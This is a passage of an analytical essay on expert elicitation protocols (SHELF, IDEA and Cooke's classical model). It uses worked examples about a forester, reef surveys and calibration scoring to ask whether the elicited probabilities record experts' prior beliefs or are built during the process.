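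These documents describe the expert in two ways. Oakley (2021), in *Getting Started with SHELF*, treats the expert as "providing points on his/her cumulative distribution function", the curve that gives the probability of a result at or below each value. This suggests that the expert already has such a curve. EFSA tells facilitators to expect people who have decades of experience but have never tried to express uncertainty as a probability distribution, though it still wants the result to represent their knowledge faithfully. That is closer to the middle view, that the knowledge comes before the number.

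### Before the first number

The organisers collect the relevant evidence in a dossier, and the experts add anything they think is missing. The dossier is mainly meant to counter people's tendency to rely on whatever comes easily to mind, such as a recent study or one of their own. It may only help an expert who already knew all the evidence to give the judgement she would have given with a better memory, but an expert who finds new evidence in it ought to change her mind.

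Sometimes an expert needs the dossier to form any credence about the quantity. In *Pain score distribution*, a study of two kinds of elbow replacement after injury, the experts had to judge pain on a 50-point scale. Earlier studies had recorded it from 0 to 10, or in words from "none" to "severe", so the organisers added data from other patients whose pain had been measured both in words and on the 50-point scale. An expert who had always thought of her patients' pain as mild or severe would have had to convert those descriptions to the 50-point scale before she could have a credence about the score.

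At this stage, EFSA lets the experts discuss the quality of the evidence but not the likely values, so that they don't anchor on one another's figures. This helps keep their first judgements independent, but it doesn't make those judgements credences the experts already held, since they have all just reviewed the same dossier.

Training takes one to two hours and includes a practice elicitation on a quantity such as the area of the Mediterranean Sea. The facilitator teaches the experts to check their answers with imaginary bets. If the forester gives a median yield of 40 cubic metres, she asks herself whether she would rather win a prize if the yield is below 40 or if it is above. If she prefers to bet on "below", her median should be lower. To check a 5% quantile, she compares a bet on a yield below it with a bet on drawing the only red ball from a bag of 20.

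An expert with an exact median would be indifferent between the two sides of the bet at only one value. If the forester is equally indifferent at 38, 40 and 42, we know her median only roughly, and she may not have a more precise one. EFSA partly concedes this by having the facilitator tell experts that precise judgements of probability are not feasible.

EFSA's best argument that experts have something definite to report is that they can recognise wrong curves. Nobody in 2014 would have accepted a curve that made it almost certain that the European Central Bank's interest rate would be 1.5% a year later, or one that spread the probability evenly between 0% and 10,000%. Even people who know little about interest rates can see that neither curve represents their beliefs. This seems right, and it shows that an expert's state of mind limits her answer before she gives one. But many curves lie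 between those two, and she can reject both without having settled on any of the others.

### The private round

Each expert first writes down a lower and an upper limit, chosen so that she would be very surprised if the true value fell outside them. O'Hagan doesn't mind whether she thinks of this as a 95% range or a 99% range, because he doubts that people can tell the difference. He asked trainees to imagine driving a taxi to Heathrow, a journey that usually takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and others a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. The answers in both groups averaged about 90 minutes. This was one small sample, but it suggests the trainees took "95%" to mean something like "very likely" rather than a 95% quantile.

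The experts set limits first so that they consider the whole range before they fix on a central value. In doing so, an expert may well think of possibilities she had never considered, and so form a new belief about the extremes. The experts later write down their medians and quartiles privately, but by then they know a little about one another's views. In EFSA's invented case, the experts' upper limits ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 bacteria per gram, and the group adopted 5,000. The expert who had written 1,000 then knew that somebody in the room took much higher values seriously.

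The facilitator also coaches the experts. EFSA warns that beginners tend to put the median halfway between the limits, and each quartile halfway between the median and a limit. The quartiles should usually be closer to the median, since values near the limits are meant to be very unlikely. Suppose the forester moves her quartiles inwards after hearing this. If she already thought a yield near her lower limit was very unlikely, the advice has helped her report what she believes. But if she had no view on how much more likely a yield of 35 is than one of 25, she has taken one from the facilitator. Because of this risk, EFSA prefers facilitators to show example curves during the practice question, when influencing the experts doesn't matter.

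Facilitators can use the roulette method instead of asking for quartiles. They divide the plausible range into about ten bins, and the expert places chips in them. If she puts three chips in one bin and one in the next, she is judging the first three times as likely to contain the true value. With 20 chips, each is worth 5%, so she can give a bin 0% or 5% but not 2%. O'Hagan says that experts find the method simple but are tempted to arrange the chips in a nice shape instead of thinking about probabilities. An expert who does this is creating a distribution based on how it looks. SHELF recommends quartiles, or tertiles, which divide the range into three equally likely parts.

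### A curve through three points

Suppose the forester considers a second site, which she knows less well, and gives quartiles of 30, 40 and 50 cubic metres. The facilitator fits a normal curve to them. In a normal distribution, the upper quartile is about 0.674 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation is 10 ÷ 0.674, or about 14.8. The 5% and 95% quantiles, neither of which she stated, are 1.645 standard deviations either side of the median, at about 15.6 and 64.4 cubic metres.

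The facilitator then shows the forester the curve and tells her what it implies, perhaps asking whether she is happy with a 5% chance of a yield above 64.4. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017), by Dallow, Best and Montague, describes the use of SHELF at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. They call it critical to give experts such feedback in real time, on their individual curves as well as on the group's.

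The expert may say yes because she already thought that about one such site in twenty would do so well. She may say yes after working it out for the first time, in which case the feedback helped to create the credence she now has. Or she may say yes only because she has no objection. The written record could easily look the same in all three cases.

The facilitator could learn more by showing her a second curve. A Student-t curve with three degrees of freedom also passes through 30, 40 and 50, but its 5% and 95% quantiles are about 9.2 and 70.8. If she would have accepted this curve just as readily, she had no definite 95% quantile, and 64.4 came from the facilitator's choice of a normal curve. The taxi exercise suggests that many people would accept either curve. Her acceptance of 64.4 is therefore weak evidence that she held this value before she saw it.

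Suppose the question reminds her of a sheltered valley where the trees did far better than anyone expected, and she says her 95% quantile should be 75. No normal curve has quartiles of 30, 40 and 50 and a 95% quantile of 75. If the facilitator keeps the normal shape and the median, the standard deviation rises to about 21.3 and the outer quartiles move to about 25.6 and 54.4, so she has to give up two judgements she made a few minutes earlier. If she would rather keep them, she needs a different curve. A Student-t curve with two degrees of freedom comes close, with a 95% quantile of 75.8, but it gives a 4% chance of a yield below zero, so the facilitator would have to look for a skewed curve.

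Her objection shows that feedback can catch a curve that doesn't fit what she knows. But she may have formed the credence only then, from knowledge she already had, as may also have happened when her answers about blight conflicted and she remembered the spores.

### From four curves to one

After the private round, the facilitator reveals everyone's judgements. These are the closest thing in the record to prior credences, even though they come after the dossier, the training and the shared limits. But O'Hagan thinks it isn't important how well the individual curves represent the experts' initial opinions, since the judgements mainly serve to start the discussion.

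The experts in EFSA's invented case begin with medians of 100, 200, 350 and 500 bacteria per gram. The expert who said 200 had assumed controlled conditions, but realises during the discussion that most journeys won't have them, and so decides in the light of new facts that his or her figures are too low. Two others hear from a specialist adviser and decide that their upper quartiles, of 1,500 and 2,000, are too high. They still think contamination might reach such levels on some journeys, but not on as many as a quarter of them. They may have learned something about bacteria, or they may only have realised what setting an upper quartile implies.

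The group then agrees on quartiles of 100, 275 and 950. The facilitator fits a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail. With only two adjustable parameters, the curve can't match all three numbers exactly, and its quartiles are about 100, 290 and 840. The experts feel that the curve understates the risk of high contamination, so they raise the median from 275 to 330 and adopt a new curve with quartiles of about 110, 310 and 900.

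Nobody in the example gives a reason for thinking that a typical journey is worse than they had supposed. They seem to have raised the median because this pulled up the top of the curve. Even there the change is small, with the probability of contamination above 2,330 rising only from about 9.3% to 10%. None of them had proposed the final median of 310, individually or as a group. EFSA offers this as an illustration of the method, and the imaginary experts call the result crude but reasonable, which may be all that a risk assessment needs. But they arrived at 310 by adjusting a lognormal curve until its tail looked right, so it would be a mistake to read the number as anyone's belief.

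The earlier figure of 275 is also halfway between the two middle medians from the private round, which is where a group might end up if it split the difference. O'Hagan says that if the group has to give another median, its members are likely to negotiate between the medians they already have. He therefore recommends a different form of question for the group stage, in which the facilitator names three values and asks for the probability that the quantity lies above or below each.

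### The rational impartial observer

The experts answer for a rational impartial observer, or RIO, so they don't have to reach a common belief. O'Hagan says this observer would see merit in everyone's opinion and agree completely with nobody, but would give more weight to the more persuasive arguments. When EFSA used the method to assess pesticides that affect the thyroid, the facilitator told the seven experts that their answer should be "not an average or compromise" (*Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*).

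The observer's distribution can't be any participant's prior credence, because it rests partly on the experts' first judgements and their discussion, neither of which existed when the workshop began. It needn't match what a participant believes afterwards either. For example, one forester might have quartiles of 10, 20 and 30, and another 50, 60 and 70. They might discuss the question without changing their minds, and still sincerely agree that someone who had listened to them both would have a median of 40.

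EFSA recognises this difference. If the group's curve is far from an expert's first judgement, the facilitator may ask whether the expert has changed their opinion or merely accepts that an observer would give weight to the other experts. The group's curve looks the same in either case, but the reply would show whether the discussion had revised that expert's credence.

A defender of the discovery view could say that the experts discover what the evidence makes it reasonable to believe. This could be true where the evidence is strong, but they would be discovering something about the evidence, not about a credence that any of them held. Using the observer also solves a practical problem. Experts with very different experience may never agree on a single distribution of their own, as Williams and co-authors mention in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method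 and SHELF*.

Users of the method have different observers in mind. According to *Dietary reference values for sodium*, an EFSA group had to express the reasonable judgement of an impartial *expert*, who would presumably know things that an ordinary listener wouldn't. In *Expert Judgment Supporting a Bayesian Network*, a study of survival with pancreatic cancer, the workshop team includes "an impartial observer (RIO)" alongside the facilitator and the recorder. A real observer could form a credence during the discussion and report it, but O'Hagan's observer is fictional, so nobody can ask that observer whether the group got the answer right.

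### An informed community instead

Earthquake-risk specialists in the United States chose another target. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy as the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). They want the final distribution to represent what the informed technical community would hold. This target is hypothetical too, because being "informed" requires knowing a given project's data and arguments, and most members of that community have not seen the data or worked through the arguments. But it concerns real specialists rather than an imaginary listener.

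The two targets can lead to different answers. Suppose four of the five seismologists on a panel favour a fault model that most of their colleagues elsewhere reject. The Sheffield observer has heard a good case for the model and might come to favour it. Under the SSHAC target, the analysts also have to allow for the colleagues who would see the same data and remain unconvinced, so their distribution would probably be wider.

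In practice, the difference may be smaller. EFSA suggests asking experts to take account of opinions they know others in the field hold, even if nobody at the meeting shares them. SHELF's website likewise says that the purpose of consulting a group is to bring together the range of knowledge in the expert community. An analyst could partly test either target by briefing a second panel in the same way and comparing its result with the first panel's. But even perfect agreement between the panels would not show what any member believed at the outset.

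### Subjective but scientific

O'Hagan accepts that the resulting probabilities are subjective. He argues that practically every part of a scientific investigation needs judgement, so scientists should aim to judge carefully, from evidence, and with as little bias as they can. On his account, the dossier, the order of the questions, the facilitator's challenges and the written record all serve this aim. The record lets readers see how the group reached its distribution and decide whether to adopt it for their own purposes.

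"Scientific" here describes how people make a judgement. The expert need not have had a probability in her head for the facilitator to measure, so O'Hagan's case works just as well if the workshop builds the number. It is less convincing as an argument that the results are accurate. O'Hagan says a proper experimental comparison of the protocols would need many real experts, randomly assigned to different protocols, and questions whose answers later became known. Because such experiments are lacking, he describes the protocols as their developers' judgements about good practice, based on partial evidence and experience.

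Readers can use the records of the 2014 workshop to question the group's judgements. The group put the probability that the rate of long-term conditions would rise by more than 4% at 0.2, although the private answers of all but one expert implied at least 0.25. O'Hagan says that the experts had reasons for keeping the lower figure when someone questioned it, but nobody wrote the reasons down. He admits that readers will rightly wonder whether the group's final judgements are fully defensible. After an informal meeting, readers would probably not have had this doubt, because they would not have seen the private answers.

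### Conformity and the facilitator

In discussion, junior experts may defer to senior ones, a forceful speaker may dominate, and a group seeking agreement may become more confident than its arguments justify. O'Hagan advises against inviting anyone who would defer to another participant or whose opinions are too firm to change. During the discussion, the facilitator brings in the quieter members, interrupts the more talkative ones if necessary, and keeps in mind that an argument isn't stronger because two people have made it. If the experts can't agree even on the observer's view, EFSA has the facilitator produce a separate distribution for each faction.

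O'Hagan reports that experts have never failed to agree in his experience. The observer may explain this, since participants can accept the group's answer without giving up their own. But experts who felt pressure to conform would also tend to agree, so this record can't by itself rule out conformity. O'Hagan also discloses in *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, a 2023 lecture, that he works as a consultant on the method.

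The private first round allows a better check. EFSA suggests that the facilitator calculate an equally weighted average of the experts' first distributions, but not show it to them, in case it influences their discussion. If the group's final distribution is appreciably narrower than this average, the facilitator should make sure that the experts really shared information and reconsidered their views.

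If we fit normal curves to the answers of the two foresters who disagree so widely, the average of the curves has outer quartiles of about 20 and 60. Suppose the foresters then agree on quartiles of 30, 40 and 50 for the observer. This distribution is half as wide, and it gives a 50% chance to yields between 30 and 50, a range to which each of them had privately given about 23%. They might have a good reason: perhaps one has learned that the soil is better than he thought, and the other that it is drier. But if they have merely compromised, they have put half the probability on a range that both considered unlikely. The facilitator can catch this by looking at the width, but that check would not reveal a problem if the group centred a suitably wide distribution on the senior forester's figure simply because she was senior.

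The facilitator can also influence the answer. He or she usually decides which curves to try and when to end the discussion, and challenges the group on the imaginary observer's behalf. The facilitator also picks the three values for which the group gives probabilities, by guessing what the experts will say. The lowest, for example, should be one that they will probably say has a 20% to 30% chance of exceeding the true value. O'Hagan thinks these values are unlikely to act as anchors because the experts have already heard so many others. This is plausible, but in his own census exercise a single figure in the first question shifted people's answers to the next one, and he reports no comparable test at the group stage.

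For contentious questions, EFSA recommends a neutral facilitator from outside the organisation. It also wants the record shown on a screen during the workshop, so that the experts can correct it as the facilitator or recorder types. This should catch a facilitator who misreports the group. It offers much less protection against one whose choice of values led the experts to say 0.2 when they might have said 0.3, because they would confirm that 0.2 was their answer.

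## The IDEA protocol: estimates before and after discussion

Under the IDEA protocol, each expert gives a private estimate before the discussion and another after it, and the experts don't have to agree. A Sheffield workshop also records what each expert thought before the discussion, but afterwards it records only what the group agreed. With IDEA, an analyst can compare each expert's two estimates to see who changed their estimate and by how much. These comparisons bear on two of the tests of discovery, namely whether an estimate stays the same when the expert learns nothing new and whether any change comes from clearing up a misunderstanding.

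### Two private rounds

The protocol began with requests from the Australian government for better judgements about biosecurity (keeping out foreign pests and diseases). *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets out its four stages.

In the "investigate" stage, each expert researches the questions and sends back a first estimate, usually within about two weeks if the panel works by email. Experts may not discuss the questions with other panel members, but they can consult anyone else and use any source. In the "discuss" stage, they see a graph of everyone's estimates under code names, along with the group's average and any comments. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The discussion is meant to settle what the question means, test people's reasoning and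 share evidence. The facilitator doesn't try to bring the group to a consensus.

Each expert then gives a second private answer, which is the "estimate" stage. Finally, the analyst aggregates these answers, usually by taking separate unweighted averages of the lower limits, best guesses and upper limits. Some analysts weight experts by performance instead, as in Cooke's classical model. Experts who drop out after the first round don't count towards the result.

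### Four questions, or three

For a quantity, the expert answers four questions in a fixed order:

1. What is the lowest value it could plausibly take?
2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your limits?

The expert gives her limits first for the same reason as in a Sheffield workshop. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean she thinks the truth is more likely to lie outside her limits than inside them, which people rarely think.

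The guide doesn't define "best guess", which could be a mean, a median or a mode. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), written for people who run trials of rare disease treatments, explains it as what the expert believes would happen on average. With a skewed quantity, two experts with the same beliefs could give different best guesses because one reports the most likely value and the other reports the average.

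To estimate the probability of a single event, the expert gives only a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* uses this form to ask whether a claim in social science would hold up if other researchers repeated the study. The form leaves out the fourth question because the answer would be a probability about a probability, which experts find hard to give. Hemming and colleagues say that both forms help experts with "constructing and converting their knowledge into quantitative form", which puts them close to the middle view.

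### An interval the expert never stated

Suppose an analyst asks a safety officer how many incidents a factory will have next year. She gives limits of 10 and 40, a best guess of 20, and 60% confidence. A colleague gives limits that he holds with 90% confidence, so nobody can compare the two intervals directly. The analyst therefore stretches or shrinks both of them to a common level, usually 80% or 90%, with the formulas

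lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C

where B is the best guess, L and U are the limits, C is the expert's confidence and S is the common level. At 80%, the safety officer's lower limit becomes 20 − 10 × 80/60, or about 6.7, and her upper limit becomes 20 + 20 × 80/60, or about 46.7.

The formula produces the 80% interval of 6.7 to 46.7 by assuming that an interval's probability grows in proportion to its width. She never said she was 80% sure of that range. If her beliefs followed a normal curve stretched wider above 20 than below it, the 80% interval would run from about 4.8 to 50.5. According to the guide, fitting a curve instead makes little difference to the graphs or the discussion, which are all the analyst needs the interval for at that point. An earlier experiment found that experts were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence levels and the analyst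 adjusted the intervals afterwards.

The adjustment matters more when it feeds into the final result. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, Ewen, Canessa and colleagues (2026) widened their experts' final intervals to 100% confidence and fitted a bounded curve, called a beta-PERT, to each. With the formula above, the safety officer's limits would become 3.3 and 53.3. A standard beta-PERT curve with those limits and a peak at 20 puts about 89% of the probability between 10 and 40. She gave that range 60%, so the curve makes her estimate look much more certain than it was.

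Experts see the adjusted intervals before the second round, and the facilitator tells them to change any that don't fit what they believe. But an expert's acceptance of an interval is only weak evidence that she already held it, as with the curves in a Sheffield workshop.

### Fourteen questions about a reef

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol with questions about the Great Barrier Reef. In 2016 they asked 76 people, who knew the reef to varying degrees, to estimate 14 quantities that monitoring programmes would soon measure, such as wind speed, the discharge of a river and the density of crown-of-thorns starfish at one site. They randomly assigned them to eight groups that each held their own discussion by email, and 58 people completed the second round. The researchers could score only 13 of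 the questions because the method of counting stranded turtles changed unexpectedly during the study.

Most of the 58 participants changed some of their estimates, but not much. Forty-four revised at least one best guess, and 45 revised at least one interval. The median participant changed three best guesses and seven intervals. Participants may have changed more intervals because they were less settled about their uncertainty than about their best guesses. But they had also just seen intervals that the analyst had stretched or shrunk, so they may have made some of these changes to correct the analyst's adjustments, not because they had changed their minds.

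To measure error, the researchers rescaled each question so that the lowest best guess anyone gave was 0 and the highest was 1. They then added 1 to both the truth and the guess, took the logarithm of their ratio, and averaged the absolute values. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is about 0.3.

| Median of the eight groups | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the best guess | 0.031 | 0.027 |
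| Share of 80% intervals containing the truth | 69% | 77% |
| Width of intervals, as a share of the full range of answers | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The rise in coverage from 69% to 77% is one more question out of 13. The typical interval width didn't change, so the groups don't seem to have gained coverage merely by widening their intervals. Individuals improved more clearly than groups. Of the 44 participants who revised a best guess, 36 lowered their average error, and the median participant's revisions moved towards the truth 67% of the time. The groups' averages moved towards the truth only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. When the researchers pooled all 58 participants into one large group, its intervals contained the truth 69% of the time in both rounds.

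Hemming and colleagues point out that they had no control group that answered again without feedback or discussion. The improvement could have come from a second look at the questions. The 18 people who left after the first round had been about as accurate as those who stayed, but those who stayed and revised their answers ended up more accurate. This suggests that the second round improved accuracy, but it doesn't show which part of it helped.

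### Misreadings, evidence and deference

An expert might revise her estimate because she misread the question, because someone shared evidence she didn't have, or because she felt drawn towards what the others said. If she misread the question, her belief about the world may not have changed. Evidence changes her belief for a good reason, while social influence may change her belief or only her answer.

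The starfish question offers examples of the first two. Participants estimated how many starfish surveyors would count on average in a two-minute tow at Rib Reef, and the eventual figure was 0.14. One participant had written 60, then apologised for the mistake, mentioned that coral cover was around 40%, and changed the answer to 0.6. This participant seems to have been working on the wrong scale. Another gave the group a fact they could use, the previous year's count of 0.05 per tow, and expected an increase, but not a tenfold one. A third had thought that Rib Reef was nearer to the town of Innisfail than to Townsville, and on checking lowered the best guess to 4. That change is harder to classify, because the participant learned both a fact about geography and which place the question was about.

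If the person who wrote 60 had believed all along that starfish were scarce, the second answer is a better record of that belief than the first. Fidelity can therefore rise during an elicitation when people misread questions, contrary to the usual assumption that it can only fall. The protocol's designers expect such misreadings fairly often. In the reef study, two of the 14 questions proved ambiguous even though the agencies collecting the data had reviewed them, and the facilitator had to reword them between rounds.

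A single misreading can also make a group seem to have learned a great deal. Hemming and colleagues' guide shows one group's answers to the starfish question, where the average fell from 10.16 to 0.32 although only three members revised their estimates. In the first round, everyone except a participant code-named LouLou had given 0.50 or less. Those answers together contributed less than 0.5 to the average of 10.16, so nearly all of the fall must have come from LouLou's revision.

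Such corrections also have a large effect on the accuracy scores. If 60 was the highest answer anyone gave to the question, changing it to 0.6 would lower that participant's average error over 13 questions by about 0.023, which is about three times the median improvement (0.008) among those who became more accurate. A few such corrections can't explain why 36 people improved, but they could account for a good part of the total gain.

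Social influence is harder to identify, because all three causes tend to move an unusual answer towards the middle. Suppose the forester says 10 cubic metres when the rest of her panel says about 40, then says 35 in the second round. She may have first thought the question was about a smaller kind of tree, learned about a plantation she hadn't heard of, or decided that four colleagues were unlikely to be wrong. Her two estimates would be the same in each case. Code names and private answers protect her from embarrassment, but she can still see the average on the graph.

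Greater accuracy doesn't rule out deference either. In the reef study, the groups' first-round averages were already more accurate than the median participant, with errors of about 0.03 and 0.04 respectively. A participant who ignored the discussion and moved towards the average would therefore usually have improved. But if everyone had moved the same fraction of the way, the averages would not have changed, and six of the eight groups' averages became more accurate overall. Something else must have happened in those groups, though it may only have been that people with extreme answers moved further than the rest.

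Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of groupthink, mainly because people changed so few of their answers. They thought participants were anchoring on their own first estimates. The small number of changes is reasonable evidence against strong pressure to conform, but people may also keep a number they made up on the spot, either out of habit or because revisiting 14 questions is a chore.

Outside news can also change answers between rounds. Late in the reef study's discussion period, newspapers began to report coral bleaching almost daily, and participants generally raised their estimates of how many reefs would show it. But many of the reports concerned the warmer north, while the question was about reefs in the south. The researchers suspect that people gave too much weight to what they had just read. A record can show that an expert revised her answer because of evidence without showing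 whether the evidence justified the change.

The written comments are the most useful part of the record for explaining why estimates changed. They can reveal a misreading when the expert admits to one, and they can show that someone told the group a fact before the estimates moved, but not that the fact caused the move. People also seldom write that they changed their answer to fit in. To separate these causes, researchers would have to randomly assign experts to see only the others' numbers, see only their reasons, or answer again with neither.

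### A panel that didn't converge

Ewen and colleagues reported how much a panel of seven experts disagreed in each round. The panel judged the disease risk of moving the sihek, a kingfisher from Guam that is extinct in the wild, to a remote Pacific atoll. For each pair of experts, the researchers divided the gap between the two best guesses by their average, then averaged the results over all pairs. On this measure, two experts who expect 2 and 6 deaths disagree by 100%.

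After discussion, disagreement rose for nine of the 20 quantities, fell for seven and stayed the same for four. The largest change was for extra deaths from West Nile virus, where disagreement rose from 69% to 120%. Ewen and colleagues infer that the experts had different mental models of how the diseases would behave, and that discussion didn't remove those differences. If the disagreement had come mostly from unclear wording, they would have expected it to shrink once the experts agreed on what the questions meant.

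That inference is plausible, but measured disagreement can rise even when experts' estimates don't move apart. If two experts expect 2 and 4 deaths and both lower their estimates by 1, the gap is still 2, but the disagreement rises from 67% to 100%. So a fact that led everyone to expect fewer deaths could have increased the measured disagreement. The results do count against general conformity. If all seven experts had moved the same fraction of the way towards the group's average, disagreement would have fallen on every quantity. One or two of them could still have deferred to a colleague, but we couldn't tell from the published figures, which describe the whole panel and not each person's changes between rounds.

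The most extensive test of the protocol came from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017), participants researched geopolitical events, made predictions about them, discussed their thinking and then gave a second private probability. The method did well against an equally weighted average of forecasts and a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Hemming and colleagues' guide also cites research from the tournament as evidence that a single round of discussion makes answers more accurate.

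These results concern accuracy, not fidelity. A forecaster who raises her estimate of a candidate's chance of winning from 40% to 70% is more accurate if the candidate wins, whether she had misread the question, learned about a new poll or copied a colleague. Later forecasts of political events also have an advantage unrelated to discussion, because more has happened by the time people make them.

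### Does the first round record a prior credence?

If any number in these studies records what an expert believed beforehand, it should be the first-round estimate. The expert gives it privately, before seeing anyone else's answer, so she has at least not taken it from the rest of the panel. Hemming and colleagues also advise organisers to hold back background data until the discussion, so that experts start with their own reasoning and don't anchor on the data.

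But by then she has been through the "investigate" stage. In two weeks she can read reports, phone a colleague outside the panel and build a spreadsheet. The reef study's questions included some past data, and some participants' comments suggested that they had used it to build a linear model. Someone who extends a line through five years of water temperatures to estimate the sixth has worked out a number that she probably didn't have when the email arrived.

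Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy in the first round. Experience would probably help if people were mainly reporting what they had learned over their careers, and matter less if anyone could look up last year's figure and adjust it. The result is only a hint in favor of the second explanation, because long experience can also leave people with confident but mistaken beliefs.

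Other panels do even more before the first estimate. Ewen and colleagues gave their experts a summary of the evidence on each disease, and software that drew a probability distribution as an expert entered her answers. Jiang and colleagues recommend sending out a full dossier, and in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts study the entire risk model first. These are sensible ways to get an informed answer, but they mean that "first-round estimate" can refer to a fairly quick judgement in one study and to the result of a guided review in another.

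The number of answers some panels require is another reason for doubt. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, experts used IDEA to score how well groups of African species hold up under nine types of land use. Plant specialists had 33 groups to consider, which makes 297 possible scores. *A place-based assessment of biodiversity intactness in sub-Saharan Africa* reports that experts had two weeks and gave an average of 155 scores each. It's hard to believe that even a botanist who knows a lot about what grazing does to grasses and succulents arrived with 155 numbers in mind. She must have worked most of them out as she filled in the spreadsheet.

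Organisers sometimes ask for a number that suits its purpose better than it reflects the expert's belief. Jiang and colleagues suggest showing clinicians how many patients' worth of data their answers represent, and advising them to adjust the answers so that the prior doesn't dominate the trial's results. Suppose a paediatrician's beliefs are as firm as if she had watched 200 patients, and the trial will recruit 40. If she followed this advice, she would report more uncertainty than she has. There are good reasons to want a cautious prior in a small trial, but reading it later as a record of what she thought would be a mistake.

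Organisers could learn how much the investigation contributes by asking the expert for a quick estimate when she first reads the question and comparing it with the one she gives two weeks later. The quick estimate would itself be an elicited probability, and she might anchor on it. It would also be the estimate most likely to reflect a misreading, so the organisers would have to ask how she had understood the question before treating any difference as a change of mind.

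## Cooke's classical model: scores against known answers

Two rounds of estimates can show that an expert changed her mind, but not which estimate was more accurate. Judging that requires the true answer, which often never becomes known for the questions a client cares about. Roger Cooke's classical model therefore scores experts on seed questions, whose answers are already known, and uses the scores to weight their answers to the client's questions, called target questions.

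Colson and Cooke (2018) accept in *Expert Elicitation* that nobody can measure how well a judgement matches the expert's belief. The model therefore compares what experts say with what turns out to be true, and leaves open whether they believed what they said before they were asked.

### Seed questions

Suppose the timber company has measured the yields of ten plantations but hasn't published them. It asks the forester and a colleague for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each yield, and then for the same quantiles for its own site. The ten plantations supply the seed questions, and the company's site is the target.

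Good seed questions are often hard to find. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, ideally want predictions from the same subject as the target, such as figures in an official report due out the month after the elicitation. In one case, the target was a parasite's effect on a species of oyster, a new combination for which there were no data. The analysts used seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. Similar substitutes are much harder to think of for a catastrophe caused by AI. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane think 15 should usually be the minimum.

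### The calibration score

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible values of a quantity into four bins. If her quantiles are right, the true value has a 5% chance of falling in the lowest bin, a 45% chance of falling in each of the middle two, and a 5% chance of falling in the highest. Let M be the number of seed questions, and s₁ to s₄ the shares of true values that actually fell in each bin. The analyst calculates

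R = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

R is zero if the shares match the expected ones exactly and grows as the difference between them increases. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose quantiles were right would get an R at least this large by chance. Analysts read it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, so it is the p-value of a standard statistical test.

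For the forester and her colleague, each term in the table is the count times the logarithm of the ratio of the count to the expected count. This equals M times the matching term in the formula.

| Where the true yield fell | Expected count | Forester's count | Her term | Colleague's count | His term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 0.693 | 4 | 8.318 |
| From the 5% quantile to the median | 4.5 | 4 | −0.471 | 2 | −1.622 |
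| From the median to the 95% quantile | 4.5 | 4 | −0.471 | 1 | −1.504 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 0.693 | 3 | 5.375 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 0.444 | 10 | 10.567 |

Doubling the totals gives an R of about 0.89 for the forester and 21.1 for her colleague. Her calibration score is about 0.83, and his is about 0.0001. Seven of the ten yields fell outside his 90% intervals, when he should have expected about one.

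The forester's 0.83 is the highest score anyone can get on ten questions, since no bin can contain four and a half true values. The chi-square distribution is also only a rough approximation with so few questions. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who give identical intervals for ten questions and differ only in four medians. One scores 0.83. The other scores 0.39 because those four medians equal the true values exactly, and the model counts a true value that equals the median as falling below it. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical expert who gets nine out of ten medians exactly right and ends up with counts of 1, 9, 0 and 0. This expert would score about 0.003, which normally marks an expert as badly calibrated.

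Exact hits like these are unlikely when the quantity is continuous, but they show how coarse the score is. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into the difference between two scores when both are above 0.05. But the model's weights are proportional to the score, so an expert with 0.83 gets more than twice the weight of an equally informative one with 0.39.

### Information, weights and the cut-off

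An expert can avoid surprises by giving very wide intervals, but these are of little use to the client. The model therefore also scores how informative each distribution is. For each question, the analyst takes the range from the lowest 5% quantile to the highest 95% quantile that anyone on the panel gave, stretches it if necessary to include the true value of a seed question, and usually adds 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this range that an expert's four bins take up, the information score for that question is

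I = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

This score measures how concentrated a distribution is, and it is zero for an expert who spreads the probability evenly over the whole range. On a range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. A concentrated distribution can still have a wide interval. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 span 60 points but also score about 1.15, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

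The analyst averages each expert's information scores over the seed questions and multiplies the average by the calibration score. An expert's weight is then

wᵢ = Cᵢ × Iᵢ ÷ (the sum of C × I over all experts who pass the cut-off)

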